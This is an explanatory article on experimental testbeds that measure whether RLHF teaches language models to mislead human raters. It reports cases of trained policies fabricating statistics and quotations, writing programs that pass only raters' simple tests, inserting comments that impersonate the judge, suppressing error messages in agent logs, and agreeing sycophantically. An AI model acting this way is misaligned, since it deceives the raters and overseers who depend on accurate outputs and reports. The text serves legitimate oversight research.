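# Experimental testbeds for measuring whether training procedures reduce deception of human evaluators

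## Why training on human judgement can teach a model to mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when they can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule that defines one. It became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one of several stages in training current language models, alongside imitation of written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

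A rater is anyone who scores or approves a model's output, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. Raters have limited time and see limited evidence, so a model can win their approval by being right or by only seeming right. Experimenters can't distinguish these cases from the approval score alone. They need a task where somebody knows the right answer but the rater does not. Researchers build testbeds around such tasks to measure whether models trained with one procedure deceive raters less than models trained with another.

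### How RLHF works

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, is still a good example of the full procedure. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. A version of GPT-3 gained a basic ability to follow instructions by learning to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time.

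Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply, so the second step fits a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and predicts how well raters would like it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who worked on Atari games and simulated robots, got by this way with human feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

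$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater prefers either answer, a lead of one point means a 73% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring one, and a lead of two points means 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. This step doesn't check whether answers are true, so an answer earns a high score because raters chose answers like it, for whatever reasons.

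In the third step the policy, which is the usual name for the model in training, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ and the KL term measures how far the policy $\pi$ has drifted from the model it started as. The penalty has a purpose that matters later: as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it keeps the policy close to the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate. A small β or a long run means more optimisation pressure, that is, a harder push towards high reward.

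Three algorithms recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), carries out the third step in small updates, clipping its objective to discourage large policy changes in any one update. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

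The choice of training algorithm probably matters little for deception. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train a model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. They expect manipulation under any training method because it comes from the imperfect feedback. Their preliminary runs with a second algorithm gave similar results, which weakly supports this.

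### Three rewards

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case of this problem, in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object ended up between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that raters watched from a single angle, from which the pose looked like a grasp. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

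In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) extended this concern to language models and distinguished three quantities that tend to be conflated under the word "reward". Correctness, $R^*$, is what the developer wants, and determining it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the judgement of one person who has only minutes. The proxy reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the automatic score that training maximises in place of that person's rating, and it usually comes from a reward model. For a programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. They observed that raters wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available.

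An invented example shows how rater approval, the proxy, can rise while correctness stays flat. A policy gives plain answers to 100 questions about long documents and gets 60 right. Raters with three minutes per answer approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so they approve 64 answers (48 + 16). Training then teaches the policy to attach a confident quotation to every answer, whether or not the quotation is genuine. Raters have no time to look the quotations up, and they now approve 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Approval rises to 82 answers (54 + 28), and the average score from a reward model that predicts the raters perfectly rises from 0.64 to 0.82. The policy still gets 60 answers right, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, has risen from 40% to 70%.

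A policy that improved honestly, by keeping its plain style and learning to answer all 100 questions correctly, would get 80 approvals, two fewer than the policy that learned to quote.

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports this pattern in real training curves. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 scorings, while the true reward hovered around zero. Over the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. The proxy rewarded surface features of the text, so the result is good evidence of reward hacking, meaning a rise in the proxy by means the designer would not want. It does not show whether a person reading the answers would have believed them.

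### Goodhart's law, applied to approval

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the later, better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. Approval is a fairly good measure of quality when nobody optimises for it, but RLHF makes it the target.

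*Embedded Agency* lists at least four ways that human approval can fail as a measure of quality. In the regressional kind, which is mild, approval is quality plus noise, so some of the most approved answers just happened to get generous raters. In the extremal kind, training pushes answers into a region where the old relation between approval and quality no longer holds. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and whose proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The third answer has the highest proxy score and the lowest quality, but it is rare before training, so the proxy looks sound until training makes that answer more likely.

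The causal kind covers features that accompany quality without producing it. For example, long answers may be better because informed people write more. A reward model can then learn to reward length and the policy can learn to pad, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes. The quotations in the invented example are also of this kind. In the adversarial kind, which is the last, the policy actively manipulates the measure. The same paper did not study this kind because the models of 2022 were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold once models were capable enough.

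How bad the failure gets depends on the raters' errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal as the measure rises without limit. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has twice the discrepancy's variance, about two thirds of every further gain in the measure is a real gain, even though the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero. They call this case benign. If the discrepancy is occasionally enormous, and tends to be so where the goal is low, raising the measure drives the goal to its minimum. So Goodhart's law alone does not predict that RLHF will make answers worse, or even that it will fail to improve them.

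### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that RLHF can teach a model to mislead has three premises: raters make predictable errors, the reward model trained on their ratings reproduces those errors, and optimisation steers the model towards outputs that exploit them.

Rater errors matter here when they are predictable, because errors in a consistent direction do not average out over many comparisons as random ones do. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random errors by assuming a 10% chance that a rater picks at random. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long, or in agreement with what they already think. Williams and colleagues add that users often cannot see what a model did on their behalf, and that they rate it before the consequences arrive. Checking that raters agree with one another does little to help, since,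 as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues, shared working conditions may push them all the same way. Whether raters err, and in which direction, depends on the people and the tasks, and has to be established by evidence.

The second premise is partly a matter of logic, because a reward model is fitted to human choices and, with enough data, must reproduce any bias in them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this for sycophancy, defined as agreement with a user's false belief. The fitted reward favours agreement, on average, exactly when the log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one, averaged over such pairs, are positive. The proof assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the form of the model, neither of which is guaranteed for real reward models.

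So how much bias survives the fitting has to be measured. Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts containing a false belief. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, which is a large share, but the correcting answers scored higher on the majority. Wen and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence. Their simple-tests proxy correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as raters correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

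A theorem partly supports the third premise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change from one policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. It proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Almost every proxy therefore allows such a change, but the theorem does not show whether training will produce it.

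Shapira and colleagues get closer to an answer. Let $g$ mark some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief. For an idealised optimiser, the change in how often the policy shows it on a given prompt is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

where the covariance runs over the answers the starting model would give to that prompt and $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the same answers. A behaviour spreads if the reward favours it and the starting model already shows it some of the time. If it shows the behaviour with probability $p$, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which vanishes when the model always or never does it.

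This explains much of the invented example. When the policy gets a question wrong every time, training has no right answers to select from its samples, but the samples may include answers both with and without a quotation. The reward then depends on appearance, because that is what varies. On questions the policy sometimes gets right, the same process would also improve correctness.

Whether the conditions hold in a given run has to be checked empirically. Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the effect by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Williams and colleagues stress that gaming of feedback "is not a given", because their model was already safety-trained and KTO explores only by random sampling, but the gaming still appeared within a few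 rounds.

The policy trains against the proxy rather than the rater, so it may learn exploits that fool only the proxy. Wen and colleagues recall a summarisation model that exploited an automatic word-overlap score and wrote barely readable text, which would mislead nobody. An exploit misleads people only if it relies on a weakness that the proxy and the rater share. I see no theorem that could establish this, so it has to be tested with real raters. When Wen and colleagues ran the test, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

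### The parts of a testbed

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used most of the design that later testbeds follow. They took games and robot tasks with a known score, hid the score from the learning system, trained it on comparisons, and then used the score to grade the result. For reference, they also trained directly on the score. Later testbeds have five parts: a policy, a source of approval, gold labels (the best available verdicts on whether an output is correct or good), a baseline procedure, and an alternative procedure.

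| Part | Wen and colleagues | Williams and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7-billion-parameter models for reading questions and for code | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Source of approval | Reward models fitted to human judgements; for code, the two simplest tests | Language models playing the user |
| Gold labels | Verdicts of three to five untimed readers; for code, about 34 tests per problem | Mostly verdicts of another model, GPT-4o-mini |
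| Baseline procedure | PPO on the proxy reward | Repeated rounds of KTO on simulated feedback |
| Alternative procedure | Training on correctness itself, as a control | Added safety data, or filtering by model judges |

The gold labels vary in reliability. A program that fails a valid test is wrong regardless of who evaluates it, but a model's judgment about whether an assistant manipulated someone can be mistaken.

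Experimenters withhold gold labels from the training they want to study for two reasons. First, developers train on approval because gold labels are missing or too expensive outside the laboratory, so a procedure that used them would solve an easier problem. Second, a label used as a training target is no longer an independent check on the model. The control run deliberately includes gold labels. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness, the policy became more accurate and its wrong answers misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed proxy caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

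Researchers have tested three alternative procedures in this way. Myopic training rewards each action only on how it is evaluated at that step, so a later reward cannot reinforce the earlier action that made it possible. In hindsight training, the rater scores an answer after seeing its consequences, real or simulated. Debate training has two models argue for opposing answers and rewards the one that convinces the judge, a language model standing in for the rater.

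## What counts as misleading a rater, and how it is measured

To compare training procedures, experimenters need a definition of misleading that applies to every output and a number that rises when misleading becomes more common. Under the usual definition, an output misleads a rater if it leaves the rater with a false belief and the rater approves the output because of that belief. The false belief is most often that the answer is right, but it can also be about the evidence for the answer or what the model did to produce it.

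This definition does not depend on the model's intentions. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses a similar one: a system deceives if its signals give the receiver false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system. In RLHF, the benefit is approval. Leaving out intent also makes the definition practical, because a rater's verdict and a gold label are usually enough to apply it, whereas a claim about intent needs evidence about the model's internal mechanism.

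### Errors, flattery, hacks and lies

A wrong answer misleads raters only when they accept it, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. Every model that makes mistakes will mislead raters sometimes, so this counts against a training procedure only if raters accept the trained model's wrong answers more often than those of the model before training, or of a model trained another way.

Sycophancy and misleading a rater overlap but are not the same. If a user wrongly believes that a medicine is safe and the model agrees, the user becomes more confident in the false belief and approves of the response for that reason. But flattery about a poem can also raise approval when the user knows it is flattery and believes nothing false. The literature often groups sycophancy and misleading together. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, uses a prompt that lists sycophancy,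 tampering with tests and deliberate underperformance as examples of a single category.

Exploits that work only on the proxy, like the barely readable summaries, do not mislead people. It is harder to tell whether an exploit would mislead people when the proxy is a model acting as a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained on a weaker model's verdicts learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its mathematics solutions. This is judge hacking, because wrong answers received high rewards. Only an experiment with people could establish whether the comments would mislead them too.

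Stricter definitions of deception require intent. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) reserves "deceit" for output that misrepresents what the system knows, with the intent to mislead and to achieve something by it. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit but involves no intent to mislead, because the second flip depends neither on the first nor on what anyone will believe.

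Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods a language model might tell: denying a trade that took place, which protects its gains, and confessing to a trade that never took place, which gains it nothing. If the model favours only the profitable falsehood, the advantage of misleading probably contributes to its choice, though the strategy may still have come from the prompt or the training data.

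The broader definition suits RLHF better, because the reward depends on what raters believe, not on why the model wrote its output. If raters approved of the coin machine's denials, and training weighted the coins to produce more of them, the machine would mislead more people without intending to. Intent matters more for lie detectors, because they test for a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it writes, and a sincere mistake has no such mismatch.

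### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically formalizes the effect-based definition for the common case where the rater sees only part of what the model did. For example, an AI agent might run a long series of commands while the rater reads only a log.

Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, meaning everything that the policy did and everything that happened as a result. The rater sees some of this and forms a belief about which runs could lie behind it. The rater's estimate, $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, is the average value of those possible runs, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so with enough comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ where it should learn $G$. Each run has an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

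$$E^+(s) = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

$J$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are the averages of $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ over a policy's runs, and $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$ are the average errors from overrating and underrating. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if raters overrate it more than the reference policy (higher $\bar{E}^+$) and it looks better to them (higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). It shows *overjustification* if raters underrate it less (lower $\bar{E}^-$) but it performs worse (lower $J$).

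Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. In the first, the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so the log shows success if the installation works and nothing if it fails. A rater who sees nothing can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried the installation. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks like a harmless omission, and RLHF favours suppressing the messages, which is deceptive inflation. In simulations, the policy switched to honest logging at exactly the level of rater suspicion the theory predicted.

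In the second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log by default, so a suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped it. The agent can prove it did the work by printing a long, detailed log, and RLHF favours this if the rater is suspicious enough. This is overjustification. It doesn't mislead the rater, who ends up with a more accurate picture, but the result is worse because the rater would prefer not to read the long log.

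Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur if the truly best policy does not maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$ and the policy that RLHF favours does not maximise $J$. In that case, the policy that RLHF favours has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so its difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. This difference always equals $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, so the policy that RLHF favours must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

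The theorem assumes that the same run always looks the same to the rater, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the best policy, and it does not determine which failure will occur. It also depends on the rater not knowing the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew the policy exactly would discount an empty log by the right amount, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Real raters probably can't know the policy that well, because it changes throughout training.

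Even an optimal policy can have some overestimation error, which is one reason to compare policies rather than look for zero error. Lang and colleagues compare against the optimal policy. Experimenters rarely have one, so they compare against the model before training or a model trained with an alternative procedure.

### Hard cases

Suppose a model misreads a long story, reaches the wrong conclusion and defends it without making anything up. A rater with three minutes accepts the argument. The model has misled the rater if we judge by effect, but it has not been deceitful by Shkolnikov's definition. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a definition between these two: an algorithm deceives if it causes someone to accept a false claim but does not itself operate as though the claim were true. The model that misread the story does not deceive under this definition as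 long as it would rely on its conclusion elsewhere.

A testbed that counts the wrong answers that raters accept treats a sincere argument for a wrong answer the same as a fabricated one. That seems right for measuring how badly raters are doing, but a rise in the count is not by itself evidence that training has taught a model to lie. The remedies also differ, because a sincere model needs to become more accurate or express more doubt.

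The opposite case is a right answer with an invented quotation. The rater wrongly believes that the quotation is in the text and approves partly because of it, so the answer is misleading under the definition. But the gold label records only whether the answer is right, so none of the measures below would change. On questions with no agreed answer, such as value judgements, nobody can show that the rater's belief is false, so experimenters cannot count how often raters are misled.

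### The measures, on one example

Three numbers describe a set of yes-or-no verdicts: the share of outputs that are right ($c$), the share of right outputs that raters accept ($a$), and the false positive rate ($f$). Approval follows from these:

$$A = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 60% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones (the false positive rate). Approval is 30% + 22.5% = 52.5%. Training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive and changes nothing else, so the false positive rate rises to 70%. Approval is now 30% + 35% = 65%.

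| Measure | Formula | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval minus correctness | $A - c$ | 2.5 points | 15 points |
| Rater error rate | $(1-c)f + c(1-a)$ | 42.5% | 55% |
| False positive rate | $f$ | 45% | 70% |
| Youden's J | $a - f$ | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | $(a-f)\sqrt{\dfrac{c(1-c)}{A(1-A)}}$ | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Every measure gets worse here, but each can also mislead the experimenter. The first two can be written in terms of Lang and colleagues' errors. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and raters also give 1 or 0, then $\bar{E}^+$ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and $\bar{E}^-$ is the share that are right but rejected. Approval minus correctness is $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$, and the error rate is $\bar{E}^+ + \bar{E}^-$.

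In approval minus correctness, right answers that raters reject cancel out wrong answers that they accept. If a model is right half the time, and raters accept 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, the gap is zero even though the raters are wrong 40% of the time. The gap can also grow for a good reason. If training had taught the model in the example to explain its right answers better, so that raters accepted 90% of them and still 45% of the wrong ones, approval would have risen to 67.5% and the gap to 17.5 points. That is larger than the gap that misleading produced, although no wrong answer had become more convincing.

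The false positive rate avoids this problem by counting only wrong answers, so it misses raters who become too suspicious and reject right ones. It also depends on the confidence level the experimenter counts as approval. Wen and colleagues asked raters for their confidence on a five-point scale and counted anything above 50% as approval, so the rate doesn't change when an argument moves a rater from "certainly wrong" to "unsure".

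The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about correctness. Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. They chose it because it uses all four combinations of right or wrong answers and accept or reject verdicts, so it can detect hacking in either direction. This matters for debate, where a critic may win by persuading the judge that a right answer is wrong. However, a fall in the coefficient does not show which direction the hacking took.

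Kenton and colleagues also note that class imbalance affects the coefficient, though less than it affects accuracy. If raters always accept 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.35 when the model improves from 50% to 90% correct, while Youden's J stays at 0.50. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, therefore recommend J, or a rescaled version of it, for choosing between judges.

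Collot and colleagues also derive from the formula for approval that, if $a$ and $f$ stay fixed, a change in correctness changes approval by J times as much. In the worked example, a ten-point gain in correctness would have raised approval by 1.5 points before training. After training, the same gain would lower approval by one point, because raters then accept wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

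Yes-or-no verdicts don't suit every task. When a user acts on advice and lives with the result, experimenters can measure the average of satisfaction minus realised utility:

$$D = \mathbb{E}[\,s - u\,]$$

Here $s$ is how satisfied the user was at the time and $u$ is how much the outcome was actually worth to them. This measure has the same form as $G_{\text{obs}} - G$, and experiments on hindsight training use it for simulated shoppers. Both quantities need a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine the size of the gap. Overrating and underrating cancel, as before. Bad luck can also produce a gap without deception. If a customer is truthfully told that a product works for nine people in ten, and it then fails for them, their satisfaction at the time was high and their utility is low.

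### When correctness changes as well

The worked example held the model's correctness fixed, but real training usually changes it. That can change the raters' error rate even when their judgment stays the same, because raters usually err at different rates on right and wrong answers. After training, the raters in the example wrongly rejected 40% of right answers and wrongly accepted 70% of wrong ones. If the model then went from 50% to 80% correct and those two rates held, the overall error rate would fall from 55% to 46%, even though the raters were no better at judging and each wrong answer was as persuasive as before.

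The raters' error rate can also rise because a model has improved. Raters who accept 60% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones misjudge 30% of the outputs when the model is right half the time, and 36% when it is right 80% of the time. In general, if raters accept a share $a$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, each percentage point increase in the model's accuracy changes their error rate by $(1-a) - f$ percentage points.

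The formula for the false positive rate doesn't include $c$, but correctness can still affect the rate by changing *which* questions the model gets wrong. For example, suppose a model gets 50 questions wrong, 25 easy and 25 hard. If raters accept 20% of its wrong answers to the easy questions and 70% of its wrong answers to the hard ones, the false positive rate is 45%. If training then teaches the model to answer the easy questions correctly, only the hard ones remain among its errors, and the false positive rate rises to 70%. These are the same figures as in the worked example, but here the rate rose only because the model became more accurate.

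Wen and colleagues dealt with this by computing the false positive rate only on questions that both the original model and the trained model got wrong. In the imaginary case, that leaves the 25 hard questions and a rate of 70% both before and after training. To have enough such questions, they drew 100 of their 250 from those both models got wrong and 100 from those both got right. The other 50 were questions that only one model got right. They then reweighted the verdicts to estimate correctness, approval and the error rate for the whole set.

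In their reading task, every question has only two possible answers, so if both models are wrong, they have chosen the same answer and differ only in their arguments. Wrong programs are harder to compare because they can pass different numbers of tests. In one pair that Wen and colleagues print, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%, but both count as wrong.

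The restriction excludes any question on which training leads the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one that is easier to defend, although this may be the worst kind of misleading. Researchers therefore have to report correctness and approval on the whole set alongside the false positive rate.

### Scoring the feedback mechanism itself

All of these measures describe how one model's outputs affected one group of raters. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) instead scores the method of giving feedback. ("Scalable oversight" means supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors.) The score measures how much better a model does under a given method when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood.

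A model first argues for the true answer to a question, and the judge states a probability $p_\top$ that this answer is correct. In a separate run the model argues for the false answer, and the judge states a probability $p_\bot$ for that one. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6, the difference in natural log probability is about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one, because the judge heard different arguments in each case.

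Earlier experiments on debate compared methods by the judge's accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to this measure using a hypothetical method, OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so a judge under OpenTrust would be very accurate without providing any supervision. The agent score difference for OpenTrust is zero, because the judge would believe a lie as readily as the truth.

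Their demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the advocates. To avoid infinite values, they reported a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$. This is twice Youden's J with probabilities in place of verdicts, and it has the advantage of comparing true and false arguments about the same questions.

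In tests by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, a judge who heard no argument scored 1.24. A single argument from one side, their stand-in for ordinary RLHF, gave 1.23, so it added nothing to the advantage that truth already had. Debate gave between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. Consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed and the judge can question it, gave only 0.28 to 0.37. They conclude that questioning the advocate makes the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants' prompt was also worded differently, so the questioning may not be the only cause.

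The benchmark does not measure what training does to a policy, because its advocates argued for whichever answer the prompt assigned and were not trained against the judge. A policy trained against the judge may find false arguments that work much better than those a model produces on request, which would raise $p_\bot$ above the benchmark's estimate. The score is also an average, so even with a good score, training could reward honesty on most questions and teach a policy to mislead on the rest. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest that future work look at the worst cases. Finally, a policy that can't work out the true answer can't choose to argue for it, however large the reward.

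## Experiments with time-limited human raters

Language models can stand in for advocates and judges, but only experiments with people can establish whether RLHF makes people worse at judging. Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment using about 150 hours of human evaluation. They trained policies on ordinary proxies for approval, without deliberately prompting or rewarding deception. Raters then had only minutes per item to judge outputs from before and after training.

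### Two tasks and three proxy rewards

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to two, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy picks one and argues for it. The programming task uses APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, and the policy writes a Python program for each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

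The starting policies learned these tasks by imitation, Llama-2-7B from 531 answers with arguments and DeepSeek-Coder-7B from 2,148 reference programs. PPO then trained them on one of three proxy rewards, two for reading and one for programming. The first reading proxy was a task-specific reward model trained on 8,525 verdicts that people with no time limit gave on answers with arguments. The second was a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one. The programming proxy was the two simplest tests, those that the most programs from the starting policy had passed.

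The 35 raters for reading came from the freelancing site Upwork. They were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per item and could see the passage. The ten raters for programming were students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. They had ten minutes per item and could run each program on their own test cases. For each task, raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions.

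### Approval rose and judgement got worse

Correctness barely rose in any of the three set-ups, but approval rose in all of them, and so did the raters' mistakes.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Rater error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
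| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |
| p-value, paired t-test across raters | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two options for each question.

The changes in approval and the error rate together show which kind of mistake grew. If correctness had stayed constant, the increase in wrongly accepted outputs would be half the sum of the two changes, and the increase in wrongly rejected outputs would be half the amount by which the change in the error rate exceeds the change in approval. Under the task-specific reward, this gives increases of 10.8 percentage points in wrong acceptances and 4.8 in wrong rejections, as shares of all outputs. Because raters made more mistakes of both kinds, approval rose by only six points while the error rate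 rose by almost sixteen. Under the other two rewards, practically all the growth in errors came from wrong acceptances.

To check whether a few unusually gullible raters had produced the averages, Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models and tested whether the average change differed from zero. The change was clearly statistically significant in the reading results. It was only barely significant in the programming result, where nine of the ten raters got worse, because the sample was so small.

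Raters don't appear to have tried less hard on the trained model's outputs. In programming they tried slightly harder, spending 558 seconds per program against 540 for the other model and writing slightly more tests, which were also more varied. In reading they used the full three minutes for both models, which is weaker evidence of equal effort because the time limit could have hidden a difference.

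### How the outputs misled raters

Both reading policies invented evidence, but the trained policy did so more convincingly. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can fool even a rater who checks the quotation. The starting policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained policy stuck to its choice and made fallacies that were harder to see, such as one invalid step in a chain of plausible ones.

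Wrong programs from the starting policy typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained policy could pass all of a rater's three to five tests. One such program passed four of the rater's tests and fully convinced the rater, but passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on tests. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters look for first. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema customers, the starting policy's program looked up earlier customers without checking that there were any, and the rater spotted this at once. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it had no such line and passed five of the rater's tests.

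Wen and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to predict the tests people write. But a policy with no representation of raters would also end up fooling them, since it was rewarded for passing simple tests and raters write simple tests. The reading results are harder to explain this way, because the general reward model was trained on users' comparisons of answers to all sorts of prompts. Critics dispute whether the training set-up gave the policies a fair chance to earn reward honestly, which is the subject of the next section.

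### What a time limit stands for

People with no time limit produced the gold labels for the reading task, so the three-minute limit is the main difference between them and the raters. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,800 words and takes about fifteen minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so raters could read perhaps a fifth of it and had to rely on the policy's argument for the rest. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training.

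Some real-world raters take even less time. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and advertise models using votes from anonymous users, who may spend a minute on each. A specialist annotator, by contrast, might have an hour. The study used only one time limit per task, so it cannot show how the effect of training varies with the time raters have.

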